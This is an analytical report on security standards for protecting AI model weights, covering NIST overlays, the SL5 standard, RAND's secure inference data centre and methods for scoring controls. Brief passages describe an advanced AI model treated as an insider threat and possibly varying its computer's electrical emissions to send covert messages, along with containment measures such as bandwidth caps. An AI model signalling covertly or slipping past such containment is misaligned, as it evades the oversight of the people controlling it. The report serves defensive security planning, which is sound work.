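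The January outline covers 11 example controls. Five are already in the moderate baseline, but NIST includes them because AI changes how an organisation should apply them. For example, AC-6 (least privilege) requires an organisation to give users only the access they need. In its draft advice, NIST extends this to software, including AI agents. It suggests giving each training process its own identity and limiting automated accounts to specific datasets, model files and computers. A lab could use that advice to limit how many programs can read its weights.

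For all 11 examples, NIST adds explanatory discussion but doesn't change the wording of the requirement. It fills in a blank for only one, RA-5, which covers vulnerability scanning. The catalog lets an organisation decide how often to scan, while the draft overlay calls for a scan when the system is deployed, after significant changes to the model, and at other intervals the organisation defines.

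NIST lists another 48 controls and enhancements that it may include, and says the selection is incomplete. Some would help protect weights, such as SC-28, which protects stored information, and SC-39, which isolates running programs from one another. Others deal with automatic voltage regulation or consent to the use of personal data. None of the 59 comes from the personnel security family, and NIST does not propose dual authorization. The moderate baseline that the overlay assumes would provide basic staff screening, but the overlay itself currently adds little protection against a bribed employee.

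### One control, two kinds of theft

SC-7(10), the enhancement on preventing exfiltration, shows how much a control's meaning can depend on the attack its author has in mind. A lab worried about weight theft would most obviously use it to stop someone from sending the model's files out of the network. Theft is a risk as soon as training produces a valuable file, and the risk may be greatest before release, when nobody outside the lab has the model.

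NIST's draft, however, applies the enhancement mainly to attackers who learn about a model or its training data by using the deployed system. They might submit carefully chosen queries, or plant data that later helps them extract more. NIST connects the control to five entries in its taxonomy and notes that extraction works better when the attacker already knows more about the model. It suggests that an organisation test for such leaks, and lets the frequency depend on how sensitive the data is.

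The draft assigns the control to deployment and maintenance but not to training. NIST reasons that exfiltration may do less harm during development, when ordinary IT measures may be able to prevent it. This is a poor assumption for a frontier lab, whose newest weights are valuable before any customer uses them, though it may hold for a company that trains a small model on its maintenance records.

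A lab could therefore implement SC-7(10) as the draft describes, by watching for suspicious queries to its public model, and do nothing new to stop an employee from uploading the weights. A checklist that recorded only control numbers would not distinguish this lab from one that had restricted every outgoing connection from its training cluster. An assessor would need to know which attack the lab meant the control to stop.

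NIST is working separately on the security of the data centres that hold the weights. *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, an article on the legal commentary site Mondaq, describes NIST's draft SP 800-239, which was open for comment until 25 September 2026. The draft sets out a reference architecture for an AI data centre and analyses how its security needs differ from those of other high-performance computing. It treats security as a responsibility shared by the data centre's operator, its tenants and the owners of the models, but puts more emphasis on the operator. A lab that rents its computers cannot implement some controls alone, so a rating that covered only the lab's own staff and software could miss a weakness in the data centre.

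### Linking controls to attacks

MITRE's *SAFEAI Full Report* also selects controls from SP 800-53 according to the attack. The attacks include poisoning, which corrupts the data a model learns from, and adversarial inputs, which are crafted to make a model fail. MITRE is also concerned with the exposure of sensitive information and hidden flaws in software and models from outside suppliers.

MITRE expects most organisations to obtain large models from others because training one costs so much, and warns that they have few ways to judge the risks of running them. Its typical reader is therefore a buyer who worries about what a model might contain. Many of the same controls apply to a frontier lab, which sells models and worries about losing one, but a buyer's list does not need to concentrate on a single enormously valuable file. MITRE also discusses residual risk, the danger that remains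 after an organisation has applied controls and other mitigations, which a bare list of controls cannot do.

A RAND table of model-weight controls, separate from the SL3 report, links controls to attacks only weakly. It has 19 controls in ten groups, including encryption, network restrictions and guards at the door. RAND connects each control to entries in threat lists published by OWASP, a non-profit that catalogs common software weaknesses, and by the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. The table doesn't use NIST's control numbers or classes of attacker.

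Sixteen of the 19 controls are labelled "Model Theft". The label shows that a control has some connection with theft, but not how much it reduces the risk. For example, one of the 16 calls for regular backups of the weights, kept in secure locations. Backups let an organisation recover a model that someone has deleted or altered, but they do not prevent theft, and each one gives a thief another copy to look for. In 2024, RAND listed the search for a less secure copy among its attack vectors.

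FedRAMP has tried to go further than labels. In 2017, a White House office sponsored a study that concluded agencies could approve cloud services through a more agile process if someone found a defensible way to decide which controls mattered most. FedRAMP then developed a method with a team from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. *Threat Based Risk Profiling Methodology* describes how it scores each control in SP 800-53 against frameworks of known threats to find the most effective ones. The same approach could distinguish the controls on RAND's list that block a common route to the weights from those that only make an investigation easier afterwards.

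### The advice to use existing lists

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* is closer to RAND's list in what it protects. Its advice on weights that a developer has not released or wants to keep for itself covers confidentiality and integrity but not availability. The profile recommends that developers implement the NIST Cybersecurity Framework or an approximate equivalent, and names SP 800-172 and NIST's high-impact baseline as options.

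These three options have very different requirements. The Cybersecurity Framework sets only broad outcomes. The high baseline lists specific controls but, unlike SP 800-172, does not address advanced persistent threats. A developer could follow the profile with any of the three, so an outsider who knew only that it had followed the profile would know little about which attackers it could stop.

The profile also refers readers to tables that match one list with another. A company certified under an international standard, for instance, can use them to see which NIST controls it may already meet. The profile highlights SC-28, an SP 800-53 control that a lab would typically meet by encrypting its stored weights. RAND's 2024 benchmarks require encryption at SL1, the level for stopping amateurs, so this control alone is a modest start.

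SP 800-172 comes closer to specifying an attacker than any other list the profile names. NIST has rewritten it since the profile appeared. Mondaq's *Contractors Should Prepare As NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* reports that the new revision, final on 13 May 2026, added 80 controls, withdrew 12 and significantly changed another 12. Much of the new material concerns suppliers, and NIST also added measures on access, network segmentation and threat detection. A lab that followed the version cited in the 2025 profile would miss these additions.

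Unlike most NIST documents, the revised list also explains what each control should do to an adversary. Mondaq describes three lines of defence: an architecture that is hard to penetrate, operations that limit the damage when someone gets in, and the ability to keep working and recover afterwards. The first two help against theft, but recovery helps much less.

Contractors may have to meet some of these requirements under particular contracts, but the new revision does not bind them automatically. The Defense Department still uses 24 controls from the 2021 version for CMMC Level 3. SP 800-172 also still has blanks for each organisation to fill in, so its strength depends partly on the defender's choices, even though it was written with foreign intelligence services in mind. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) uses SP 800-172 and SP 800-53 to defend against the most capable of those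 services.

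## Two designs for stopping the most capable states

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work in March 2025, wrote the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* for labs that may have to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. It released version 0.1 in March 2026 as an overlay on SP 800-53. In August, RAND published a design for a data centre at the same security level. The design starts from the system's layout instead of a list of controls. RAND says engineers could build such a centre now, while the Task Force is working towards 2028 or 2029.

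### The Task Force and its attacker

The Task Force, which started inside a think tank, exists because labs on their present course will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. It wants labs to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, rather than adopt it immediately. They would therefore have to do the slowest work in advance.

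About 100 specialists contributed to the draft, including security engineers from frontier labs, government security experts and people from data centre companies. The acknowledgements include OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, with a note that those listed do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

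The attacker is an operation in RAND's OC5 category, with about 1,000 experts, years of work and up to $1 billion. The authors mainly have in mind a lab close to automating its own AI research, which they expect to earn more from using its best models internally than from selling access to them. If they are right, cutting those models off from the internet would cost the lab less than it would today.

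The draft also protects more than RAND's 2024 benchmarks did. Besides the weights, it covers research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, the data that goes into a model, and the model's outputs. It aims to prevent sabotage and outages as well as theft. The draft treats a misbehaving AI model as a kind of insider threat but leaves measures specific to that danger for a later version.

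### An overlay on an unfinished base

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* gives three reasons for its overlay format. It describes SP 800-53 as "battle-tested" and the usual choice for high-security organisations. Organisations that already use NIST's controls could adopt an overlay more easily than a new standard. And an overlay shows only what SL5 adds to existing requirements.

The first reason, wide use, is weaker than it sounds, because NIST warns that its baselines do not address advanced persistent threats. Wide use shows that organisations can work with the catalog, but not that the catalog can stop a foreign intelligence service. The third reason depends on readers knowing what the additions are added to. The full standard is meant to build on Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's cloud category for Secret information, but the detailed mapping is left to future versions, so labs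 do not yet have a settled base for the additions.

Version 0.1 is deliberately limited to measures that a lab must plan years ahead, such as constructing buildings, buying hardware and setting up a staff vetting programme. It has 43 controls and enhancements from ten families. One of them, an inventory of suppliers, comes from SP 800-161, NIST's guide to supply chain risk, and nine others include an instruction to apply that guide. The draft supplies parameter values for 19 of the 43. A lab that implemented all 43 would still need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines.

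A related web tool, the *SL5 Control Catalog*, also starts from Impact Level 6 but changes the selection of controls and adds new ones. Users can add overlays for further assumptions, including one for treating AI as an insider threat and one for distrusting construction firms. These assumptions affect which controls a lab needs, and the overlays make them explicit, whereas a fixed list can hide them.

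The agenda for a data centre security workshop that NIST (2026) planned for July includes a talk on the overlay by Lisa Thiergart, who leads the Task Force, in the same session as a talk on RAND's SL3 standard. This suggests that both groups want their lists to influence federal guidance, but it does not mean that NIST endorses either one.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

SC-7(10), the enhancement on preventing exfiltration, requires an organisation to stop information from leaving without permission and to test its defences at intervals it chooses. In the accompanying discussion, NIST suggests methods such as watching for unusual traffic and scanning files as they leave. Many of these methods depend on recognising the theft, and an attacker years ahead of public knowledge may know how to disguise it.

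The Task Force adds a physical limit that works even if nobody notices the attack. Its standard places the most sensitive models in weight enclaves, isolated groups of computers that contain only the software they need. Hardware at the edge of each enclave caps how much data can leave per second. The Task Force wants labs to set the cap low enough that copying a model would take too long to be worthwhile.

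Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte. At one gigabit per second, an ordinary speed for an office network, a thief could copy them in a little over two hours. If the lab capped outgoing traffic at one megabit per second, the copy would take about 93 days, which is still too short when the attacker can work for years. A cap of ten kilobits per second would stretch it to about 25 years, but would let through only about 25 pages of plain text a minute, so the lab would have to limit the model's output. A thief who compressed the weights would need less time.

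The measure therefore assumes that a model is much larger than the output the lab needs from it. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* says that a lab must use other controls if this is not true. It also suggests ways to save bandwidth. The lab could keep systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, remove the model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer out, or have the model send out only a plan for an experiment, which a weaker model outside would carry out.

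The cap is unspecified because it depends on the size of the model and the threat. The frequency of exfiltration tests is also left blank.

The design allows transfers above the cap if they use encrypted drives, so the lab has to guard against an insider who takes a drive. The authors also want to protect research ideas, but this is harder because a useful training method might fit on a single page, which would pass through even the slowest link.

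### Screening without a government's records

PS-3 requires an organisation to screen people before giving them access to a system, and to screen them again under conditions and at intervals it chooses. It does not specify how thorough the screening must be. A related control, PS-2, requires the organisation to rate the risk of each position and set screening criteria for it.

The Task Force replaces that freedom with five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office access at SenL-1 to custody of the weights at SenL-5. Everyone completes a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the US government's background questionnaire. For the top two levels, the lab also interviews the candidate and verifies references. Staff report foreign contacts from SenL-3 upwards and travel from SenL-4 upwards. At SenL-5, some restrictions continue after they leave the job.

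Other controls rely on the same levels. Only people at SenL-5 may enter the most secure areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present there at all times. At least one SenL-5 custodian must approve any operation on the weights that needs dual authorization. If a state placed its own agent at SenL-5, that agent would meet the level requirement of several controls at once, but a second person would still have to be present in those areas or approve the operation.

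The Task Force's draft for SL5 sets rescreening intervals of 18 months for SenL-1, shortening to 13 months for SenL-5. RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL3 is stricter on intervals alone, asking for extensive screening every six months for people with access to the weights. However, the two checks may differ in depth, and the Task Force also wants continuous monitoring that can trigger an early check.

The bigger problem is that a company can check applicants only against sources that private employers may legally use. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls its system the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but leaves open whether that is good enough. Labs may need classified contracts, information from the government, or new legal powers. The document also leaves unresolved how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent level, and how much staff monitoring privacy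 laws in California and Illinois would allow.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the writing of RAND's 2024 report, proposes that federal agencies develop the screening process for AI staff, with changes to employment law if necessary. He cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules as a precedent. Under this plan, a lab could not reach SL5 on its own, because the government would have to do part of the work.

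### Where the catalog runs out

SP 800-53 includes controls on doors, visitors and electronic emissions, but it has no direct equivalent of the Task Force's rules on constructing a secure facility. Those rules are in a separate chapter and are based on Intelligence Community Directive 705, which governs the rooms where US officials handle highly classified intelligence.

The walls, floor and ceiling of such an area form a continuous barrier. It has no windows unless safety codes require them, all its equipment is wired, and shielding keeps radio signals inside. Separate treatment of the power supply stops outsiders from learning what the computers are doing by measuring their electricity use. For the racks inside weight enclaves, the paper calls for shielding that weakens signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power, because states can extract information from emissions and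 an advanced AI model might deliberately vary its computer's emissions to send a message.

The draft uses government rules but not government inspectors. The lab's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies the facility, so an outside analyst who accepted the certificate would be relying on the lab's judgement of itself. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* lists as an open question whether this self-certification gives any meaningful assurance.

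The authors apply existing catalog controls to adversarial data, such as training examples planted to corrupt a model. They treat this data as malicious code under SI-3 and as forbidden information under AC-4(15). The lab holds all outside data in a separate staging area while automated detectors examine it, and people review what the detectors flag. But the authors concede that the best available detectors are inadequate against sophisticated attackers, so a lab could install every required detector and still let in poisoned data. The isolation and reviews help only if the lab finds the attack at that stage.

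A lab could link the less sensitive parts of its SL5 network across distant sites, using two encryption devices in series from different suppliers so that a flaw in one product would not expose the traffic. The authors also do not know whether even this could resist the most capable states. They do not allow direct network links between weight enclaves, so a lab that trained one model across several cities might have to carry updates between them on encrypted drives. They mention daily delivery as a speculative option, and accept that such training may not be feasible.

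The authors also ask for AI chips with security features that manufacturers have yet to combine in one product. Each chip would control access to its own memory, so an attacker who took over the surrounding computer could not read the weights. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a protected part of the computer's main processor for some of this work, and their threat model excludes physical attacks. Manufacturers must design such features into a chip before production, so a lab that waits until it needs SL5 will ask for them too late.

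### RAND's special-purpose data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) avoids some of these problems by limiting the facility to inference, which means running a model that has finished training. The design divides the facility's systems into strictly separate parts, connects them with one-way devices, and uses mathematical proofs to check the rules for passing information between them.

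A data diode lets data cross in only one direction. An optical version has a light source on one side and a sensor on the other, with nothing to carry a signal back. An attacker who took control of the receiving computer could not send data back through it. But a centre that answers questions must let questions in and answers out, and a diode that lets answers out would also let the weights out. So the partitions and the rules for crossing them matter as much as the diodes.

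The proofs come from formal verification, in which engineers describe exactly what a component should do and then prove that its design always does it, whereas ordinary testing tries only some of the possible inputs. Formal verification suits small components that rarely change, because every change can require a new proof. This helps explain why RAND wants minimal features built for one purpose. A proof still depends on its assumptions. If the engineers did not describe the chip's electrical emissions, for instance, the proof cannot rule out a leak through them.

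Work by a RAND researcher earlier in the year shows how to arrive at such a design. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) used STPA, a safety engineering method that begins with the losses a system must prevent and derives constraints on its behaviour. They contrast it with work that starts from threats or technical controls. They listed the steps a data centre has to carry out, removed every step and feature they could, then set the constraints for what remained.

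They ended up with a centre that runs fixed software without networking, tolerates delays and interruptions, accepts few physical inputs and needs hardly any staff on site. They also concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose facility has "limited upside". They base this conclusion on their experience of the design exercise, and their slides don't compare attacks on the two kinds of facility, so it remains a professional judgement.

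The measures overlap with the catalog. SP 800-53 already lists one-way transfer among the enhancements to AC-4, and the Task Force also isolates its enclaves and restricts the code they run. But the Task Force strengthens a data centre that supports most of a lab's work, while RAND gives up some of that work so that fewer things need protection.

That choice can make a control list hard to apply. SI-2 requires an organisation to install security updates within a set period, but a centre with fixed software may install very few updates. An assessor would have to either accept the isolation and the proofs as compensating controls or mark the centre down for something its designers consider a strength. Availability controls are hard to apply for the same reason, because NIST's high baseline requires much work to keep systems running, while Comer and Young accept interruptions in return for better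 protection.

RAND continued to use lists, publishing its SL3 controls three weeks after this design. It proposes improving existing systems to protect against criminals and dishonest employees, and constructing a new building to protect against the most capable states.

### Why SL5 now seems possible

In a 2024 report, RAND wrote that no one could yet achieve SL5 and that some of the necessary work might take about five years. Others planned around that estimate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for example, cites the report for the view that security against the most capable states could take many years, and argues for an early start. Yet just over two years after that report, RAND says that labs or governments could implement its secure inference centre "today using proven technologies".

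The two statements concern different facilities. RAND's 2024 benchmark had to protect weights while a lab trained, studied and used its models, and any loss of speed or access would have hampered the staff's work. The 2026 design protects a trained model in a centre with fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access. RAND acknowledges that these conditions limit the centre's general usefulness, and recommends such a centre for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

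| | *SL5 Standard for AI Security* | RAND's inference centre |
|---|---|---|
| Work it supports | Training, research and internal use | Running trained models |
| Starting point | SP 800-53 controls and facility rules | Separate partitions, one-way links and proofs |
| Software | Changes after testing and approval; freer experiments outside the enclaves | Fixed |
| Connections | Isolated network that may span several sites | Limited, with one-way devices |
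| Readiness | Target of 2028 or 2029 | Possible with existing technology |

The new design also resembles the device that RAND proposed for SL5 in 2024 and modelled on the hardware security module. An inference centre applies the same idea to a whole facility, since customers receive the model's answers but never its weights.

Nevo had already proposed starting with inference. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* argues that no existing facility or plan could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the top operations of the most capable states. It recommends small pilot centres that run models but do not train them, followed by full-scale facilities costing tens of billions of dollars. The pilots could also serve as emergency shelters for models whose importance becomes clear only after training. RAND's claim is compatible with this plan, because a restricted centre could be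 feasible years before one that supports all of a lab's work.

"Today" refers to the technology, not an opening date. RAND still recommends detailed design and prototypes, and nobody has shown that a completed centre would stop an OC5 operation. Work on the Task Force's side has also moved on to prototypes. According to MATS, a research training programme, Thiergart now heads an organisation called Security Level 5 that is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier labs.

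An inference centre would not help the lab that the Task Force has in mind, which uses its most valuable models to design their successors. Such a lab has to change its code constantly and let its models experiment, and the centre's fixed software would allow neither. The lab would also have to train each model somewhere else before moving it into the centre. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, Thiergart said that weights still sometimes sat on researchers' own laptops. If a state copied a model from one of those laptops, it would still have the copy after the lab moved the original into a secure centre.

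## How a list of controls becomes a score

A list of controls becomes a score when an assessor marks each control and combines the marks according to a rule. The simplest rule counts how many of the required controls a lab has implemented. Other rules deduct more points for serious gaps, withhold a level until every control it requires is in place, or give more weight to controls that stop common attacks. These rules can give the same lab very different scores, so a score means little unless the reader knows which rule produced it.

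### Marking a single control

NIST's SP 800-53A, a companion to its control catalog, explains how to assess each control. It breaks the control into determination statements, short claims that an assessor can find true or false. To decide, the assessor can examine documents, records and settings, interview the people who do the work, or test the system by running it and comparing the result with the expected one.

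For SI-2, the control on repairing software flaws, an assessor might read the patching policy to find the lab's deadline, ask administrators how they handled the last urgent update, and scan a sample of servers for missing patches. NIST does not expect assessors to use all three methods on every control, and it lets organisations decide how thorough to be. Two labs could both earn "satisfied" for SI-2 even if one assessor scanned every server and the other mostly read documents.

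The Defense Department (DoD) has its own scoring rules for contractors under CMMC. The regulation, as reproduced in eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology* in June 2026, allows three findings for each requirement. A requirement is Met if the evidence satisfies every applicable objective and Not Met if even one fails. It is Not Applicable if it does not concern the firm's systems, which counts the same as Met. Assessors cannot accept drafts or unapproved policies as evidence.

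If a requirement is Not Met, the firm must schedule the repair in a plan of action and milestones, but it loses the points until it finishes the work. Under the regulation, the assessor marks a requirement as Met despite a "temporary deficiency" if the firm reviews the problem in its operational plans and can show progress towards correcting it. The same applies to an "enduring exception", such as old equipment that cannot run the required software, if the firm describes it and any mitigations in its security plan. A firm with known weaknesses can therefore still have a perfect score.

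### Plain coverage and inherited controls

Plain coverage gives every control the same weight:

**Coverage = controls met ÷ controls required**

A lab that has implemented 250 of the 262 controls on RAND's SL3 list has 95 percent coverage. The calculation is easy to check and to repeat each year, and it needs no judgement about which controls matter most. But a lab would score the same 95 percent whether it lacked 12 minor controls or the 12 most important ones.

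The figure also depends on how the assessor treats inherited controls, which another organisation carries out on the lab's behalf. A lab that rents computers from a cloud provider usually inherits the locks and guards at the data centre. It shares other controls with the provider. Under SI-2, for example, the provider might patch the underlying machines while the lab patches the software it runs on them. An assessor who credited the lab with all of SI-2 because the provider patches promptly would overlook whether the lab patches its own software.

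FedRAMP has asked cloud providers for a customer responsibility matrix, which shows the parts of each control that the customer still has to do. FedRAMP announced in *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026) that a more flexible configuration guide will replace the matrix. It also plans to work with government agencies on standard baselines that separate the provider's duties from the customer's.

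The DoD scoring regulation has no separate finding for inherited requirements. Bastion's help page *Scoring, conditional status & POA&M eligibility* treats them as satisfied and deducts no points, but Bastion is a software vendor, so its practice is weak evidence of how official assessors decide.

Suppose a cloud provider carries out 40 of the 250 controls in place at a lab, and the full list has 262. If the assessor credits the lab with the provider's controls, coverage is 250 of 262, or 95 percent. If the assessor leaves them out of both numbers, coverage is 210 of 222, which also rounds to 95 percent. If the assessor counts only the lab's own work against the full list, coverage falls to 210 of 262, or 80 percent. Crediting the lab makes sense when someone has checked the provider, because a guard protects the weights equally well whether employed by the lab or the provider. Without that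 check, the assessor is taking the provider's word for 40 of the 250 controls.

### Severity weights: the Defense Department's method

The Defense Department scores contractors on the second revision of SP 800-171, although NIST has since published a third. DoD's *CMMC Alignment NIST Standards* gives the total as 110 requirements in 14 families, with a maximum score of 110. A contractor starts with the maximum and loses points for each requirement that it does not meet:

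**Score = 110 − the sum of the point values of all requirements not met**

The regulation assigns the values according to what could happen if the requirement were missing.

| Points lost | Requirements | Likely effect of a gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42 | Significant exploitation of the network, or theft of the data | Repairing software flaws |
| 3 or 5 | 2 | Depends on how much the firm has done | Multifactor login |
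| 3 | 14 | Specific and confined | Giving users only the access they need |
| 1 | 51 | Limited or indirect | Protecting the confidentiality of backups |
| No value | 1 | Assessment cannot go ahead | Having a system security plan |

Only the two requirements with variable values allow partial credit. A firm that requires multifactor login only for administrators and remote users loses three points, and one that does not use it loses five. For encryption, a firm loses three points if its product is not validated under the federal standard and five if it does not encrypt the data. For every other requirement, a firm loses the same number of points whether it has nearly met the requirement or ignored it. A contractor that has a security plan but meets no other requirement would score −203.

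Because requirements carry different weights, two firms with the same coverage can get very different scores. If two firms each miss 12 of the 110 requirements, both have 89 percent coverage. A firm that misses 12 one-point requirements scores 98, while one that misses 12 five-point requirements loses 60 points and scores 50. The first firm's omissions may all be minor, but the second may have failed to patch its software, limit logins to authorised users and remove the accounts of people who have left.

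The department chose these weights for contractors' networks, and they would not necessarily suit an AI lab. A contractor loses only one point each for failing to protect the confidentiality of backups and failing to control where sensitive information may flow, although both matter a great deal for keeping model weights inside a lab. An analyst who used the method for labs would have to set new values and would need some evidence for them.

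### The CMMC pass mark

A contractor gets full CMMC Level 2 status by meeting all 110 requirements, but it can get conditional status with some unmet. According to CustomsMobile's *Plan of Action and Milestones requirements*, a copy of the regulation, the contractor's score divided by the number of requirements must be at least 0.8, so it needs at least 88 points. No unmet requirement may be worth more than one point, except for encryption that works but lacks federal validation.

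A few one-point requirements must also be in place regardless of the total. *CMMC Conditional Status*, a guide to the rule by the security company TrustedSec, lists control of connections to outside systems as one of them. The firm then has 180 days to close every gap and pass another assessment, or the conditional status expires.

The firm that scored 98 could therefore get conditional status if none of its 12 gaps were among these compulsory items, but the firm that scored 50 could not. A third firm that met every requirement except repairing software flaws would score 105, seven points more than the first, and would still be refused. In deciding who passes, the weights mostly separate the requirements a firm may leave for later from those it may not, and the total only limits how many minor ones it may leave.

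Confidence in a score also depends on who does the assessment. Under the methodology that DoD (2020) published before CMMC took effect, a contractor's self-assessment carries only "Low" confidence. The department's October 2024 CMMC rule, published in the Federal Register as *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification CMMC Program* (2024), provides for both self-assessments and assessments by outside firms. It set out a plan to introduce the requirements in four phases over three years.

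### Gates

A gate awards a level only to a lab that has every control at that level and at all the levels below it:

**Level reached = the highest level at which no control is missing, there or below**

Each security level (SL) in RAND's 2024 benchmarks also requires the measures from the levels below it. Under a strict reading, a lab with 250 of the 262 SL3 controls (95 percent) gets no credit for SL3. A lab that had every measure for SL2 and SL3 but lacked one from SL1 would not even reach SL1. RAND offered the benchmarks as guidelines and did not apply them this strictly.

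CMMC uses pass-or-fail gates in two places. A firm must meet every Level 1 requirement and cannot defer any to a later repair plan. It also needs the maximum Level 2 score before it can begin a Level 3 assessment. At Level 3, each of the 24 additional requirements is worth one point. According to the eCFR text, this count is simpler because the firm has already met all of Level 2.

The argument for a gate is that an attacker needs only one way in, so 250 good controls may not make up for a missing one. But a gate gives a lab with one gap the same result as a lab with 200, and doesn't show whether either is making progress. A gate therefore works better alongside a coverage figure than in place of one.

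A gate is also very sensitive to marking mistakes. If an assessor wrongly fails 1 percent of controls that are in place, and the mistakes are independent, a lab with all 262 controls has only about a 7 percent chance of passing, even though its expected coverage is 99 percent. A lab that lacks one control can also pass if that control is wrongly marked as met. Any scheme that uses a strict gate for a list this long therefore needs a way to recheck failures and a rule for accepting alternatives.

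### Linking controls to attack techniques

The remaining approach gives a lab credit for the attacks that its controls address:

**Attack-weighted score = sum of (attack weight × share of the attack stopped) ÷ sum of attack weights**

To use this formula, an analyst needs a list of attacks, a weight for each attack, and a judgement about which controls stop it. The usual list is ATT&CK, MITRE's catalog of techniques that attackers have used in real operations. It sorts the techniques by purpose, such as first getting into a network or moving stolen data out of it.

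MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense matched the attack techniques in ATT&CK to the controls in SP 800-53. MITRE says the security company AttackIQ, the Center for Internet Security and the bank JPMorgan Chase collaborated on the project, which produced more than 6,300 links. The analysts started from ATT&CK's advice on countering each technique, then judged which NIST controls correspond to it. Each link is a yes or a no, so it does not show whether a control stops the technique completely or only helps, or whether it works without other controls.

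*An investigation of security controls and MITRE ATT&CK techniques* (Rahman and Williams, 2022) analysed the links between 298 controls and 188 techniques. It found that 197 of the controls had no link to any technique, and that 53 of the techniques had no link to any control. Many of the unlinked techniques let an intruder learn about the system, for example by listing its files. System monitoring (SI-4) was linked to the most techniques, 120, while half of the 101 linked controls had six or fewer links.

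They then compared the controls by how many techniques each addressed, how many alternatives it had, and how often 125 criminal groups and 544 pieces of malware used those techniques. They estimated a technique's risk by multiplying its likelihood by its severity. Likelihood was the share of these groups and programs that used the technique, and severity depended on how many other stages of an attack it accompanied. They used these comparisons to pick 20 controls for organisations to adopt first, which together are linked to 134 techniques.

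That result depends on counting a technique as addressed if any control is linked to it. A lab with just those 20 controls would have 7 percent of the 298 controls but address 71 percent of the techniques. Adding the other 278 would raise that to only 72 percent, because the whole catalog is linked to just 135 techniques. This rule gives the other 278 almost no credit, even though the first 20 may not work without them.

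The choice of rule can greatly change how much credit a lab gets. The technique with the most linked controls, stealing carelessly stored passwords and keys, has 35. A lab with only one of them in place would get full credit if any control is enough, 3 percent if the analyst counts the share in place, and nothing if the analyst requires all 35. Rahman and Williams caution that stopping this technique may take several controls together, so full credit for one is too generous. But requiring all 35 would turn the score back into a pass-or-fail test.

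The figures for exfiltration, the stage at which stolen data leaves the network, show a similar problem. SI-4 alone is linked to all nine exfiltration techniques in the study. A lab that monitored its network could claim to have addressed all of them, even if it had never capped its outgoing traffic and its monitoring had never detected a theft.

### What the ATT&CK mapping leaves out

The mapping has larger gaps concerning a lab's own staff. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 Mapping Scope*, it covers technical and operational controls that counter specific techniques. It leaves out the control families on personnel security, physical protection, training, auditing and incident response, and does not map enhancements separately from their base controls.

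Several of the measures that could stop a bribed engineer get no score of their own, because staff screening is in the personnel family and measures such as AC-3(2), which requires approval by two people, are enhancements. A lab that required a second person to approve every copy of its weights would get the same credit for AC-3 as a lab that let one administrator copy them.

Those omissions were reasonable for a project about technical attacks, but an analyst rating an AI lab would have to fill the gaps, because RAND's attack vectors include bribery, break-ins and extortion. Some of the 197 controls with no links may do little against an attacker, while others address attacks that ATT&CK does not describe or that the project's analysts chose not to map.

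The mapping also goes out of date. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *best defense is a security capability mapped to attack* (2024) notes that ATT&CK changes twice a year and that the links to controls fall behind. The Center's mapping for ATT&CK 14.1 lists 4,995 links across ten control families. Three of those families, on access control, configuration and system integrity, account for 71 percent of the links. Two analysts using different versions of the mapping could score the same lab differently even if the lab had changed nothing.

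Later work still relies on these links. *SMSI* (2026), a method for recommending controls to operators of industrial and other physical systems, gives each control-technique pair a score of 0.72 if it appears in the mapping, plus up to 0.28 for similar wording. A pair that the Center left out can therefore never outrank one it included, however useful the control might be. The paper reports perfect precision when the method looks up controls in the mapping, but this only confirms that the program returns what the Center's analysts wrote.

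### FedRAMP's protection values

FedRAMP used finer judgements than yes or no. Its scorers came from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the General Services Administration, the Interior Department and several contractors. They began in 2019 with the moderate baseline from the previous edition of SP 800-53 and the National Security Agency's list of more than 200 attacker techniques. This work took almost a year. When NIST revised the catalog, they did the same for the high baseline, using 686 combinations of tactic and technique from ATT&CK.

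For the second round, the FedRAMP team saved time by starting from the Center's links. They could give an enhancement the same score as its base control, or a new score with a stated reason. For some controls that the Center had not covered, they reused the links of a related control, and they scored the rest by identifying attacks that each would counter. This filled some of the gaps in the Center's mapping, but partly by assuming that related controls work alike.

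The scorers rated whether each part of a control gave limited, moderate or significant help in protecting against a technique, detecting it and responding to it. They used a form of the Delphi method, in which experts exchange estimates and reasons until they reach a consensus. FedRAMP then combined the ratings into a protection value:

**Protection value = sum over techniques of threat weight × (0.4 × protect + 0.3 × detect + 0.3 × respond)**

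The threat weights came from a heat map that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency maintained. Suppose the three ratings are worth 1, 2 and 3, and a technique has a threat weight of 10. A control that gives significant protection against that technique, limited detection and no help with response would gain 10 × (1.2 + 0.3), or 15 points. The control's score is the sum of its points across all techniques.

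FedRAMP's worked example is AC-2, the control on managing user accounts. Eight of its 11 parts have a value of 63.25 and three have a value of 20.63. FedRAMP adds each distinct value once, so the control scores 83.88. This keeps a control from rising in the ranking just because NIST divided it into many parts, but a reader cannot tell from the total which of the eight higher-scoring parts a provider has failed to implement.

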